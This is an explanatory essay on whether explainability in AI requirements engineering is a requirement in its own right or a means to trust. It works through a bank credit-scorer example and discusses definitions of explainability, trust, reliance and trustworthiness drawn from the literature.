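# Explainability in requirements engineering for AI: a requirement in its own right or a means to trust

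## What requirements, explainability and trust are

Explainability is a system's capacity to become understandable to a particular person, in a particular respect and context. Organisations that commission AI systems increasingly include it in their specifications, which makes it a concern of requirements engineering, the work of finding out, writing down and checking what a system must do and how well. For example, a bank might be specifying an AI credit scorer that reads a loan application and estimates the risk that the applicant will not repay. A loan officer would look at the estimate and then grant or refuse the loan. During drafting, someone might propose the requirement "The scorer shall be explainable".

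Different people at the bank could all want that line in the specification, but for different purposes, and a different system would satisfy each of them. The marketing department may want it because customers will trust a scorer that comes with reasons. The risk department hopes officers who see the reasons will catch bad scores. The lawyers expect a regulator to ask for reasons. Someone else may think that a bank owes reasons to a person it turns down, whether or not the reasons change anything.

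### Requirements and acceptance criteria

*Glossary of Requirements Engineering Terminology* (Glinz, 2025) gives "requirement" three related meanings: a need that a stakeholder perceives, a capability or property that a system shall have, and the written record of either. A stakeholder is anyone who influences the requirements or is affected by the system. The bank's applicants are therefore stakeholders, even though they will never log in to the scorer. They are affected persons, meaning people whom a system helps to make decisions about.

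A functional requirement concerns a result or behaviour that one of the system's functions must provide. For example, the scorer shall return a score for every complete application. A quality requirement concerns how well the system behaves, including its speed, security or usability. For example, the score shall appear within two seconds. Much of the literature calls quality requirements "non-functional". Glinz also applies that term to constraints, such as a rule that the scorer run only on the bank's own servers.

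Researchers disagree about whether explainability is a functional or a non-functional requirement. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, counts it as non-functional because it constrains how developers build a system and does not specify a function. Habiba, Bogner and Wagner (2024), in *Towards Explainability as a Functional Requirement*, call it an essential functional requirement. The disagreement matters less than it seems to, because the bank can state explainability requirements in either form, as Glinz notes engineers may do for security. It could write "the refusal letter shall list the main reasons", which describes a function, or "applicants shall understand the main reasons", which describes how well that function works. A letter that listed the reasons as database field names would meet the first requirement but not the second.

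Either version needs an acceptance criterion, the test that decides whether the system meets the requirement. *From Quality Properties to Practice* (Obaidi, Droste et al., 2026) gives an example of a requirement without one. A practitioner using a language-model drafting tool wrote that a mathematics app should offer explanations to make its interface easier to understand. The requirement mentioned tooltips and clear error messages, but not which parts of the interface confused people, when an explanation should appear or how anyone could check the result. Among the requirements drafted with the tool, developers gave this one the lowest median rating for how much it would help them build anything. That median was still +1 on a scale from −3 to +3, so a lenient reviewer may well accept a requirement that nobody can test.

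"The scorer shall be explainable" has the same gaps. To close them, Obaidi and colleagues want each requirement to state the actor, the trigger, the system's behaviour and the expected outcome, with measurable criteria. The practitioners they surveyed also valued correctness, but the researchers left it out of their guideline because nobody can tell from the wording alone whether a requirement matches what a stakeholder needs. The bank can judge that only if it knows why the requirement is there.

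### Goal models

Requirements engineers record the "why" in goal models, which are diagrams of goals, sub-goals and the relations between them. *Towards an Approach for Analysing the Strategic Alignment of Software Requirements* (2013) explains that reading such a diagram upwards from an element shows why the element is there, and reading downwards shows how the designers mean to achieve it.

The *iStar 2.0 Language Guide* (Dalpiaz, Franch and Horkoff, 2016) defines a notation in which a goal is a state of affairs with clear-cut criteria of achievement, such as "application decided". A quality is an attribute that somebody wants to a certain level, precise or vague, such as "applicants' trust". A task is an action, usually done to achieve a goal. Contribution links run from such elements to a quality and carry one of four labels. "Make" means that the source gives sufficient evidence for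 the quality, "help" that it gives weak evidence for it, "hurt" that it gives weak evidence against it, and "break" that it gives sufficient evidence against it.

In the bank's model, the task "show refused applicants the main reasons" might have a "help" link to "applicants' trust" and a "hurt" link to "secrecy of the scoring formula". The link to trust is a guess about how people react, and drawing it in the model is not evidence that the guess is right. Kästner, Langer and colleagues (2021), in *On the Relation of Trust and Explainability*, call the general form of this guess the explainability-trust hypothesis, which holds that explainability is a suitable means of producing a stakeholder's trust. The four link labels also don't show how much trust the bank would gain for a given loss of secrecy, because they express sufficiency rather than quantity.

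The diagram shows how much the explanation task depends on the hypothesis that explanation increases trust. If the task's only helpful arrow leads to trust, evidence against that hypothesis removes the task's whole justification. The task is still justified if another helpful arrow leads to "applicants can correct errors in their files".

### A definition with six variables

In 2019, Köhl and colleagues opened the discussion among software engineers with a template. It requires anyone who demands explainability to name the system (S), the people who should understand it (the target group G), their situation (the context C), what needs explaining (the explanandum X) and the aspect of it that matters to them (Y). *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems*, published the same year, concluded from this that explainability is relative, meaning that a system is explainable only in certain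 aspects and to certain groups.

Chazette, Brunotte and Speith (2021), in *Exploring Explainability*, reworked the template after reviewing 229 papers and debating rival definitions with six philosophers and psychologists. On their definition, a system S is explainable in an aspect X, relative to an addressee A and in a context C, if and only if some entity E, the explainer, enables A to understand X of S in C by giving a corpus of information I, the explanation of X. In symbols:

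*Explainable(S, X, A, C) ⇔ there are an E and an I such that E, by giving I, enables A to understand X of S in C.*

Whoever writes the requirement must choose four of the six variables, S, X, A and C, or the sentence has no definite meaning. E and I only have to exist. Strictly speaking, the scorer is therefore explainable to an applicant if an engineer would come over from the head office and spend an afternoon talking the applicant through the model. A bank that wants something better must also fix E and I in the specification.

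Chazette and colleagues also collected values for the variables from the literature. The aspect can be, among other things, a single decision, the reasoning behind it, the general relation between inputs and outputs, the model's internal parameters or its accuracy. Time pressure and the stakes shape the context. They describe loan officers as users of a system, loan applicants as affected parties, and regulators as a class responsible for oversight. Applying the definition to the bank yields three requirements.

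| Variable | Refused applicant | Loan officer | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| System S | the credit scorer | the credit scorer | the credit scorer |
| Aspect X | the grounds for refusing this application | the reasoning behind this score, and the scorer's accuracy on similar files | the general relation between inputs and scores, across all applicants |
| Addressee A | a layperson who knows her own finances | a trained lender who does not know how the model works | an examiner with technical staff |
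| Context C | at home with a letter, deciding whether to complain | a few minutes per file, with power to override | an inspection lasting weeks, with power to demand changes |
| Explainer E | the component that writes the refusal letter | a panel on the officer's screen | the bank's model documentation and the analysts who present it |
| Information I | the few facts that counted most against her, in plain words | the weight of each factor in this score, with error rates for similar files | data descriptions, the model's structure, test results for different groups of applicants |

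Success in one column does not carry over to the next. The regulator's dossier would not help the applicant understand her own refusal, and her letter would not let the regulator see a pattern across ten thousand refusals. The columns can also conflict, since the factor weights that help an officer could help a dishonest applicant game the scorer.

Because the definition depends on understanding, each column suggests a different test. Chazette and colleagues point to questionnaires and usability tests as established ways to find out what a person has understood. The bank might ask applicants which facts counted against them and compare their answers with the record. It might also ask officers to predict how a change in income would affect the score.

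The definition does not explicitly require I to be true. A reader could argue that it does so implicitly, because nobody understands a refusal through a false account of it. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) makes the requirement explicit by defining an explanation as provably correct information that measurably contributes to understanding. The paper supports this change with an analysis of earlier definitions and two imagined traffic scenarios, so the case for it is conceptual. Leue et al. also think provable correctness is attainable because the systems they have in mind correspond to models from the ground up, which is much less clear for a scorer that learned its rule from past loans. The concern behind the proposal still applies to the bank. A letter can cite "short employment history" because applicants find that plausible, even though the postcode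 mostly determined the refusal. A faithful explanation gives the real grounds for the output, but a test of how satisfied or convinced applicants feel would not distinguish it from the misleading letter.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust is an attitude that a person holds towards a system. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022) adopts Lee and See's (2004) definition, under which a person who trusts an automated system expects it to help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. This trust can be unwarranted. Kästner and colleagues describe a judge who greatly trusts software that assesses defendants, although the software is racist.

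A system is trustworthy when trust in it is warranted, which roughly means that it works properly and the person would have good grounds to believe so. A system can be trustworthy without being trusted. Kästner and colleagues describe an elderly driver who is suspicious of new technology and does not trust the navigation system, despite knowing that it is reliable and will get the car safely to its destination.

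Reliance means acting on a system's output, whatever one's attitude to the system. A loan officer may think the scoring system is crude but still follow it on every file because forty files are waiting and the manager questions each override. Raees and Papangelis (2026) note in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that a person may have little trust in a system and still have to rely on it. Greater trust also does not always lead to greater reliance. Scharowski and colleagues cite a 2003 experiment by Dzindolet and others in which people rated some automated aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them.

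Researchers measure the two with different instruments. For trust they use questionnaires, such as a twelve-item scale from 2000. For reliance they watch what people do, and one common measure is the weight of advice, the share of the distance towards the system's advice that a person moves:

*weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).*

If a bank officer first puts the risk of default at 10 per cent, sees a score of 20 per cent and settles on 15, the weight of advice is 0.5, because the officer moved halfway towards the score. This measures the officer's behaviour, not how the officer feels. Yet Scharowski and colleagues found experimenters using the word "trust" for measurements of both. Lai and Tan studied people trying to spot fake hotel reviews and reported that explanations raised trust, which they measured as the share of cases in which participants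 went along with the machine. Cheng and colleagues studied explanations of a university admissions algorithm and reported that they did not affect trust, which they measured with a survey scale. The two findings need not conflict, because the studies measured different things.

Appropriate reliance means following a system's output when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is under-reliance. If the scorer is right on 90 files out of 100, an officer who always follows it will also be right on 90. Raees and Papangelis would call this compliance, because the officer has not distinguished good scores from bad ones.

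### Three meanings of "in its own right"

Someone who calls explainability a requirement in its own right may be claiming any of three things. The division below keeps these claims separate, but it is not standard in the field and does not come from any of the works above.

Explainability is *separately specified* when it has its own entry and acceptance criterion in the specification, so that the scorer could pass every other test and still fail the one for explainability. It is *valuable in itself* when it would be worth having even if it had no further benefits. It is *mandatory* when a law, regulator or contract requires the bank to provide it, whatever its effects.

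A requirement can be separately specified and mandatory even if it is valued only as a means to something else. A fire exit is marked on the architect's plan, an inspector measures its width, and the building code requires it, but people value it only for what it does in a fire. The reasons in the bank's refusal letter could be similar. The bank can test whether applicants understand them, with a pass mark, while caring about the result only because it hopes to gain the applicants' trust. Or a law may oblige the bank to give reasons even though the legislators' only aim was to let people contest mistakes.

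A project team may also value explainability for its own sake without listing it as a requirement. The team may believe that giving people reasons is a form of respect, yet write nothing about it beyond "the scorer shall treat applicants fairly". Explainability will then probably be dropped by the first round of budget cuts.

Several authors deny that explainability is valuable in itself. Deters, Droste and Schneider, in *A Means to what End?*, regard it as a means to quality goals such as transparency and user satisfaction. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) treats explanation methods as an intermediate step towards a final goal, such as debugging a model or winning a doctor's confidence in it, and calls for evaluating them with that goal in mind. A specification can still list explainability separately, but the acceptance criterion determines whether that entry is a requirement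 for explainability or for trust. If the bank accepts the scorer once a survey shows that applicants trust it, the requirement is for trust, and explanations are one way to meet it. If the bank instead tests whether applicants understand their refusals, the requirement is for explainability, even if the bank values explanations only as a means to another goal.

The bank can find out which claim it is making by imagining a survey in which refused applicants had read and understood the reasons in their letters but trusted the scorer no more than before. If trust was the only purpose, the bank can drop the requirement. If the bank thinks reasons are worth giving for their own sake, the requirement still has a purpose, though something cheaper or more urgent may take priority. If the law requires the letters, the bank must send them whatever the survey finds.

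## The view that explainability is a means to trust

One of the main reasons people give for requiring explainability is that explanations will lead others to trust the system. Kästner and colleagues formulated this idea as the explainability-trust hypothesis in order to dispute it. To show how common it was by 2021, they cited 68 works that connect explainability with trust, the earliest from 1983 and most from 2016 or later. That figure does not show how many of these works include a test of the connection, and they claim only that many researchers assume it "at least implicitly".

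They quote seventeen of these works. Twelve link explanations to trust with little or no qualification. Some authors write that explanations raise trust, others that people will not trust an opaque system without them. A bank that accepts only the second claim cannot conclude that people will trust its scorer once it comes with explanations.

The other five quotations are more cautious. They state that explanations "could" help, or that they lead to appropriate trust, meaning trust that fits how well the system works. Suppose the bank's scorer relies heavily on postcodes, and a loan officer who learns this from an explanation trusts the scorer less. The explanation has failed if the goal was more trust, but it has worked if the goal was appropriate trust. Kästner and colleagues connect the difference to two motives. A company may want more people to use its product, whether or not the product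 deserves it, while legislators and the public want reliable technology to get the trust it deserves.

Requirements engineers still make both kinds of promise. Habiba, Bogner and Wagner (2022), in *Can Requirements Engineering Support Explainable Artificial Intelligence?*, state without qualification that explanations increase stakeholder trust. *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability* (2026), a study at the lorry maker Daimler Truck, makes the more cautious claim that physicians, judges, drivers and bankers need explanations to "appropriately trust, assess, and act on AI outputs".

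### Trust in published guidelines

Organisations that build or buy AI systems give the same reason. Balasubramaniam, Kauppinen and colleagues (2022), in *Transparency and Explainability of AI Systems*, examined the published AI ethics guidelines of sixteen organisations, thirteen of them Finnish and three global. Nine were professional services or software companies; five, including a banking group, sold to consumers; and two were public bodies responsible for taxes and social security. The researchers coded texts, slides and videos from the organisations' websites line by line for quality requirements. Two of them then separately coded the passages on transparency and explainability word by word, and settled their disagreements in meetings.

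Fourteen of the sixteen organisations had guidelines on transparency, and thirteen of those treated explainability as part of it. Ten gave reasons for being transparent, and the most common was users' trust, which five named. Two mentioned security, two wanted outsiders to be able to assess or scrutinise their systems, and one wanted people to know whether the AI was deciding or only recommending. One guideline reads, "To build trust among employees and customers, develop explainable AI".

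Balasubramaniam and colleagues conclude that the organisations' "prime goal" was to build and maintain trustworthiness. Their count doesn't support so strong a claim, since only five of the sixteen organisations gave trust as a reason, and those five wanted their users' trust rather than trustworthiness. The researchers caution that guidelines may not reflect what an organisation does. Customers can also read these documents, so companies have a motive to write about trust whatever their engineers intend.

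The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), drafted by an expert group, make explicability one of four ethical principles, alongside respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm and fairness. Explicability requires open processes, honest communication about what a system can do and what it is for, and decisions that can be explained, as far as possible, to the people affected. The guidelines call it crucial for building and maintaining users' trust. They also say that people cannot properly contest a decision without such information, a reason that would hold even if explanations had no effect on trust.

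### How an explanation could produce trust

Kästner and colleagues describe a mechanism that makes the hypothesis plausible. Suppose a loan officer opens a file and sees that the scorer estimates a 20 per cent risk of default. A panel beside the score lists two missed payments in the past year and debts that take up half the applicant's income, so the officer understands what drove the score. She finds that these factors match the ones she thinks a careful lender would use, which gives her a reason to trust the scorer.

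The same process can reduce trust. If the panel had listed the applicant's postcode first, the comparison would have given the officer a reason to distrust the scorer. By this mechanism, explanations should increase trust only when the system's grounds look good to the reader. This supports claims about appropriate trust better than claims that explanations increase trust in general.

The clinical case study *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* offers some evidence for the comparison step. Clinicians became willing to trust a system's predictions once they could investigate and evaluate them in detail. These clinicians usually assessed the same risk themselves, so they could compare the system's predictions with their own. A refused loan applicant may have nothing to compare the decision with, because she knows whether she missed two payments but not how much they should count.

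Even an expert's standard can be wrong. An officer who has always considered self-employed people bad risks will place more trust in a scorer with the same prejudice because its grounds match her own. A faithful explanation does not prevent this, because it accurately reports grounds she mistakenly approves of.

Still, a defender of the view can point out that many people have little besides an explanation on which to base their trust. An applicant sees one decision from the scorer. The bank may wait years to learn whether a loan it granted was a good one, and it rarely finds out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. A new officer or an applicant therefore cannot build trust by watching the scorer's record, as someone might with a weather forecast, but can judge an explanation on the first day.

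### The substitution argument

A bank that wants people to trust its scorer could simply write "applicants shall trust the scorer" into the specification. Kästner and colleagues sketch an argument for requiring explainability instead, which they go on to reject. Written out in full, it runs:

1. The system's stakeholders must trust it.
2. Trust is vague, hard to measure and largely outside a designer's control, so it makes a poor requirement.
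3. Designers can build explainability into a system and check that it is there.
4. Explainability produces trust.
5. Therefore the specification should require explainability in place of trust.

Experiments alone cannot establish that stakeholders must trust the system, because that is somebody's goal. People who set this goal usually also hold the empirical belief that users reject systems they distrust. Obaidi and colleagues warn that people may reject a system that leaves their need for explanation unmet. The belief that distrust leads to rejection is more plausible for applicants, who can borrow elsewhere, than for officers whose manager makes them use the scorer.

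Whether trust is too vague to specify is a conceptual question, separate from the empirical question of how well anyone can measure or control it. Questionnaires can measure trust to some degree, but developers' lack of control over it is a more serious problem. Kästner and colleagues point out that a person's trust depends on advertising, earlier experience with similar systems, general attitudes and the opinions of friends and family. An applicant may distrust the scorer because the bank once refused her brother, however well the developers did their work.

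The claim that designers can build and check explainability is also empirical, and it is only partly true. According to Obaidi and colleagues, a requirement with too little detail leads to inconsistent explanations that are hard to validate, and one with too much may be impossible to implement. But explainability has one clear advantage over trust. The bank can check an applicant's understanding against the record of what determined her score, whereas no record shows how much she ought to trust the scorer.

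The explainability-trust hypothesis, which holds that explainability produces trust, is the premise that most needs evidence. Asking stakeholders whether they want explanations will not provide it. Obaidi and colleagues describe a "why-not mentality", in which people say yes when asked if they want an explanation because the drawbacks do not occur to them. Only experiments that measure trust with and without explanations can test the premise. Kästner and colleagues reject the substitution argument because several such experiments found that explanations had no effect on trust or reduced it.

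The claim that trust is too hard to measure is compatible with the claim that explanations produce it if researchers measure the effect once, on everyone's behalf. Someone has to measure trust to know that explanations produce it, but not every organization that uses explanations has to. A dairy heats milk to a set temperature for a set time without counting the bacteria in every carton, because earlier experiments established what the heat does. Similarly, a bank could specify explanations without surveying its own applicants, provided that experiments had shown an effect on similar people with similar explanations.

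This reply leaves a weakness in the argument. If trust depends largely on things that designers cannot control, explanations, which they can control, may account for only a small part of it. The hypothesis is that explainability is a suitable means to trust, but to leave trust out of the specification, the bank would need to know that explanations produce enough of it.

Requirements engineers can also make the substitution without arguing for it. *Requirements Engineering Framework for Human-centered Artificial Intelligence Software Systems* (Ahmad, Abdelrazek and colleagues, 2023) sorts requirements into six areas, one of which is "explainability and trust". Its description of that area is almost entirely about what to explain, to whom and when. Trust comes up mainly in warnings that users need realistic expectations so that they do not trust the system too much, and that displaying the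 system's confidence in a prediction can sometimes cause mistrust.

Balasubramaniam and colleagues propose a sentence template for explainability requirements, adapted from the "user stories" of agile software development. A user story states who wants a capability and ends with "so that" and the business value. Their template names the addressee, the aspect, the system, the explainer and the context, but has no "so that". A bank might use it to write "As a loan officer, I want to get an explanation of the reasoning behind a score of the credit scorer from the screen panel when I review a file". If the bank wants the panel so that officers will trust the scorer, testing the panel against this requirement will not show whether they do.

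### Trust in goal models

A goal model records why each element is there, so it should make the purpose harder to forget. Liaskos, Mylopoulos and colleagues (2024) begin *Modeling and Reasoning about Explanation Requirements using Goal Models* by writing that services which explain a system's actions let stakeholders "develop trust" that the system complies with its objectives and limitations. They extend the iStar 2.0 notation to specify such services and try it on a meeting scheduler.

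In their model, a person who wants explanations has explanation goals, such as knowing why certain people are on the list of potential participants. Designers break each goal into tasks. In one task, the person who calls the meeting must enter a justification for each person on the list. In another, the system answers questions from a template. If someone asks why Anita is on the list, the system checks that she is, looks up the justification and puts it after the words "Because, according to the initiator".

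This work is good evidence that designers can build explainability into a system. Liaskos and colleagues' analysis turned a general wish for explanations into a specific new function, a place to enter justifications, and they programmed a prototype that answers questions about simulated meetings. However, the scheduler follows rules that its designers wrote, and the researchers leave systems that learn their own rules, such as a credit scorer, to future work.

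Their example model does not include trust. Its qualities are inclusivity and quick scheduling, which depend on whether the organiser collects people's timetables by phone or from their calendars. Reading the diagram upwards from an explanation goal therefore does not lead to trust, even though the researchers give trust as the reason for having explanations.

The bank could add the missing link to its own model, but it would have to choose a label for it. The substitution argument works only if that label is "make", which stands for sufficient evidence, since the bank would be relying on explanations alone. The mechanism that Kästner and colleagues describe justifies at most the weaker label "help", because an explanation can also expose bad grounds.

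Liaskos and colleagues seem to want people to trust a system only when that trust is warranted. One of their prepared answers is that the scheduler's choice went against the initiator's guidelines although an alternative was available. That answer would probably lower a participant's trust, so including it makes sense only if the aim is appropriate trust. They also write that stakeholders should be able to trust AI systems "justifiably", citing Kästner and colleagues for the word.

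Navarro, Lavalle and colleagues, in *Requirements Modeling and Elicitation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence Based on i*, call explainability "key in gaining user trust" in any domain. Their goal-modelling language includes "social" indicators that a team can use to check how an explanation affects its users. The bank could use one to record applicants' answers to a trust questionnaire, and would then at least find out if its explanations were failing to build trust.

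### When something else would produce the same trust

If the bank values explanations only for the trust they produce, it should compare them with other ways of producing trust. Suppose that refusal letters with reasons raise applicants' trust by half a point on a seven-point scale, and that giving each applicant the phone number of a named employee does the same for half the money. The bank should then pay for the phone line and drop the explainability requirement. If an advertising campaign raised trust as much for even less money, the bank should choose that instead. Concern for trust would also give it no reason to prefer faithful explanations to invented ones, provided applicants found both equally convincing and never discovered the invention.

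A bank that wants appropriate trust can rule out advertising and invented reasons, because they raise trust in a bad scorer as easily as in a good one. It cannot rule out an independent audit with published error rates on the same grounds, because an audit would also help people trust a good scorer and distrust a bad one. The audit might also cost less than explaining every refusal. A defender could reply that an audit covers the scorer as a whole, whereas an explanation lets an applicant spot a mistake in her own file. But on this view, spotting the mistake matters only if it makes her trust more appropriate. If the audit did that equally well, the bank could stop explaining refusals and still have the appropriate trust it wanted.

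## The view that explainability serves trustworthiness, whether or not people trust

The bank might send out refusal letters with reasons for a year and find that applicants trust the scorer no more than before. Kästner and colleagues give three reasons why an explanation may fail to raise trust.

An explanation may not increase trust because the person already trusts the system completely. A panel of reasons cannot increase the trust of a new loan officer who assumes that computers do not make mistakes. The explanation may also reveal a fault, as when the officer sees the postcode at the top of the panel. Or the person may not understand the explanation, or may be unable to use it to evaluate the system, like the applicant who does not know how much her missed payments should count.

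Kästner and colleagues think all three are common. They cite evidence that some people trust automated systems highly from the start, that developers use explanation methods to find bugs, and that many of these methods produce output too technical for laypeople. This evidence does not show that the same causes kept explanations from raising trust in the experiments. To find out, they suggest starting with a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies. A meta-analysis of the general relation between explainability and trust, *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?*, appeared four years later, in 2025.

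Only a failure of understanding is clearly a defect in the explanation. A bank that judged its panel by a trust survey could improve the survey result by removing the postcode from the panel while the scorer still used it. Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023), in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, observe that explanations can help people identify wrong outputs as well as right ones, and that researchers who speak of increasing trust tend to neglect the wrong outputs. Kästner and colleagues treat their three reasons as further grounds for not using an explainability requirement in place of a trust requirement.

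### A two-part definition of trustworthiness

They propose that engineers aim first for trustworthiness, which they define as follows. A system S is trustworthy to stakeholder H in context C if and only if:

(a) S works properly in C, and

(b) if H came to believe (a), H would be justified in believing it.

Kästner and colleagues deliberately leave "works properly" vague and warn that meeting every written requirement may not be enough. A hiring system has to be fair to work properly, even if nobody put fairness in the specification. The bank's scorer would have to estimate risk accurately for the people who actually apply, without treating any group unfairly. A scorer that does this for salaried customers might not do it for the self-employed, which is why the definition includes a context.

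The justification condition, (b), concerns what a person would have good grounds to believe, whatever she believes now. It can hold for an applicant who has never thought about the scorer. Kästner and colleagues adopt an internalist notion of justification, which roughly means that a person's grounds must be accessible to her own mind. A favourable test report locked in the bank's safe therefore gives the applicant no justification. In their example, a new system for detecting cancer may be trustworthy to the engineer who understands it in detail but not to his friend the oncologist, who has no insight into how it works. Similarly, the scorer could be trustworthy to its developer but not to a loan officer, even though it is the same scorer with the same error rate.

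Explanations can help satisfy the justification condition. An accurate explanation can help the officer understand the scorer, and that understanding can give her grounds to believe that it works properly. She can have these grounds without trusting the scorer.

### When trust and trustworthiness come apart

Kästner and colleagues use the term "unwarranted trust" for the judge who trusts racist software, and "failed trust" for the elderly driver who doubts his reliable navigation system.

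Small changes to their examples produce the other two combinations. If the court replaced the software with a fair program, and the judge studied its test results before trusting it, her trust would be warranted. If the driver's navigation system ran on twenty-year-old maps and he refused to follow it, he would be right to distrust it.

Trust can also be unwarranted when the system works well. The oncologist might trust the cancer detector because she likes the brochure. If the detector happens to be good, her patients come to no harm, but she would have trusted a bad one with an equally attractive brochure.

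A survey of trust cannot distinguish these cases. Judges could report high trust in a fair program or a racist one, and drivers could report low trust in good maps or bad ones. The bank would therefore need to know whether its scorer works properly before it could tell whether a rise in applicants' trust was good news.

### Three reasons for putting trustworthiness first

Kästner and colleagues would like systems to be both trusted and trustworthy, but they give practical, moral and sustainability reasons for prioritizing trustworthiness.

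The practical reason is that designers should concentrate on what they can control. They can improve a system and supply evidence about it, but they can do little about a user's temperament or her friends' opinions. This comparison is convincing, but Kästner and colleagues go too far when they describe proper working as "clearly controlled at design time". A scorer that learned from past loans may become inaccurate when the economy changes. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a virus-detection system that loses accuracy as the virus mutates. The bank therefore has to keep testing the scorer after launch to keep control over whether it works.

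The moral reason is that neglecting trustworthiness leads to one of two bad results. Either most people eventually stop trusting the system, or they trust it by mistake, with possibly devastating consequences. Kästner and colleagues add that a trustworthy system will often have better consequences even if nobody trusts it. This is true only if people act on its output. If judges ignored both a fair program and a racist one, neither would affect their sentencing. The argument is stronger where people rely on a system whether or not they trust it, as loan officers do when their manager questions every override.

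Where use is voluntary, distrust can deprive people of a good system's benefits. *Trust in AI* (Afroogh, Akbari and colleagues, 2024), a review of 329 papers, reports that lack of trust has limited the adoption of AI in fields including manufacturing, medical imaging and finance. This gives trust moral weight of its own, but it does not refute the moral reason, since wider use of a bad system would be worse.

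The moral reason supports building a scorer that works, but it doesn't by itself support explaining the scorer. Defendants are better off with a fair program because it works properly. The judge's grounds for believing that it does make no difference to them unless those grounds help her decide when to overrule it. To justify explaining its scorer on moral grounds, the bank must also show that explanations help people catch the scorer's errors, which only experiments can establish.

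The sustainability reason is that people's trust depends heavily on their experience with a system, so a bad scorer will eventually disappoint people who trusted it because of its marketing, while a good one can gain trust gradually. Schlicker and colleagues cite findings that complicate this prediction. Laypeople seem to give a few personal experiences more weight than the results of large-scale testing, and early errors affect trust more than later ones. An officer who sees two of the scorer's rare errors in her first week may keep distrusting it, even if it predicts risk more accurately than she does.

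Putting trustworthiness first does not remove the need for trust. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (2025) challenges the assumption that explanation always comes before trust, and argues that people may need trust because explanation is difficult. An officer who cannot follow the panel has to either take the scorer on trust or ignore it, and if she takes it on trust, it matters even more that the scorer works.

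### How people judge whether a system is trustworthy

Nobody can observe trustworthiness directly. In *Towards Warranted Trust*, Schlicker and Langer (2021) adapt two psychological models of how people judge what they cannot see, and propose that people infer trustworthiness from cues. Someone who meets a talkative stranger in colourful clothes may conclude that the stranger is an extravert. A loan officer may likewise judge the scorer's trustworthiness from an error rate in the manual, the maker's logo, a score that looks wrong or an explanation.

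Perceived trustworthiness matches actual trustworthiness only to the extent that the cues and the person meet four conditions, illustrated here with invented examples from the bank.

| Condition | What it requires | How the officer's panel could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The cue is a good indicator of how trustworthy the system is | The panel has a friendly cartoon face, which a bad scorer could have too |
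| Availability | The person has access to the cue | The panel omits the error rate for self-employed applicants |
| Detection | The person notices the cue | The error rate is behind a faint link that officers never open |
| Utilisation | The person interprets the cue correctly and gives it the right weight | An officer takes "85 per cent accurate" to mean that 85 per cent of applicants will repay |

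The model helps identify what is wrong with an explanation. A refusal letter that lists the real grounds as database field names gives the applicant a relevant cue she cannot use. A letter with invented reasons in plain words is easy to notice and interpret but not relevant, because the bank could write the same letter whatever the scorer had done. Schlicker and colleagues describe explainable AI research as an attempt to make relevant cues available, and expect this to be especially hard for opaque models such as deep neural networks.

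People also pass cues on to each other. A certification body may test the scorer and award a label, which a loan officer then takes as evidence. Schlicker and colleagues call such labels, along with manuals and colleagues' recommendations, secondary cues. These cues save the officer from testing the scorer herself, but they reflect the standards of whoever produced them. If the certifier checked only accuracy and an applicant cares whether her postcode counts against her, a label awarded in good faith could still mislead her. Secondary cues can also be fraudulent, as Volkswagen's emissions data were.

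A person can use every cue she has well and still reach the wrong conclusion because a crucial cue is missing. Schlicker and colleagues would call her assessment justified but inaccurate. If an officer trusts a scorer that fails on self-employed applicants, and the bank never gave her the error rate for that group, the bank should correct the panel before it retrains her.

The model is a conceptual proposal that draws on earlier experiments. It does not predict how much weight people will give an explanation compared with a logo or a colleague's opinion. Schlicker and colleagues leave that question to future experiments.

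### Objections to the link with explanation

Explanation is only one way to justify the belief that a system works; an independent audit or a good test record could also justify it. *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (2022) counts evidence from social, organisational and industrial processes outside the model among the legitimate cues to trustworthiness. Bigdeli et al. (2025), in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*, argue that explainability does not imply trustworthiness, and that people can be justified in using a tool without a justification of the tool itself. *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences* (2026) is stricter, holding that opacity directly undermines a clinician's reasons for believing that a system is trustworthy. That seems too strong, since good trial results give a clinician a reason to believe that an opaque system is trustworthy.

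Kästner and colleagues can accept this objection, because they claim only that explanations are one way to provide justification. They can also reply that an audit covers only the scorer as a whole. An officer who learns from an audit that the scorer is right on 95 files out of 100 still has to decide whether the file in front of her is one of the other five, as Schlicker and colleagues note about end users. If the panel shows that the score depended on an income figure she knows is out of date, she has a reason for doubt that the audit could not have given her. This reply applies less to a regulator, who mainly wants to know about the general pattern.

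Audits must also meet certain conditions. *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries* (2026) requires that anyone relying on evidence be able to evaluate it without the producer defining both the claim and the test. A test that the bank designed, ran and marked itself would give an applicant little justification. The paper also warns that a customer and an auditor may need different evidence.

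A second objection is that Kästner and colleagues' definition of trustworthiness conflicts with their practical reason for preferring it. They prefer trustworthiness because designers can control it, but under their definition it varies from one person to another. Suppose the scorer once confused an applicant's brother with somebody else. The applicant then has evidence against the scorer that her neighbour lacks, so the same letter justifies her belief less than it justifies his.

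Schlicker and colleagues allow even more variation, because they make trustworthiness relative to each person's standards. In one of their examples, a novice would consider a diagnostic system trustworthy at 85 per cent accuracy, while an expert would insist on 95. In another, two people both want skin cancers classified with 90 per cent accuracy, but a system that achieves 95 per cent on light skin and 80 on dark skin meets the standard for only one of them. Donati, Inverardi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Checklist*, conclude from this kind of dependence on user and context that engineers should not treat trustworthiness as a checklist. They worry that companies will use checklists for "ethics-washing", labelling systems trustworthy based on technical performance alone.

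The best reply is that the bank has to control the supply of evidence, not how people respond to it. It can list its groups of stakeholders, find out what each already knows and make suitable grounds available to them. In the cue model, the relevance and availability of cues depend on the system, and a clear layout can help people detect them. Kästner and colleagues acknowledge that designers' control is incomplete, but their comparison with trust requires only more control, not complete control. The applicant whose brother was wronged remains a hard case, but her doubt is reasonable, and the bank could answer it by investigating what happened to him.

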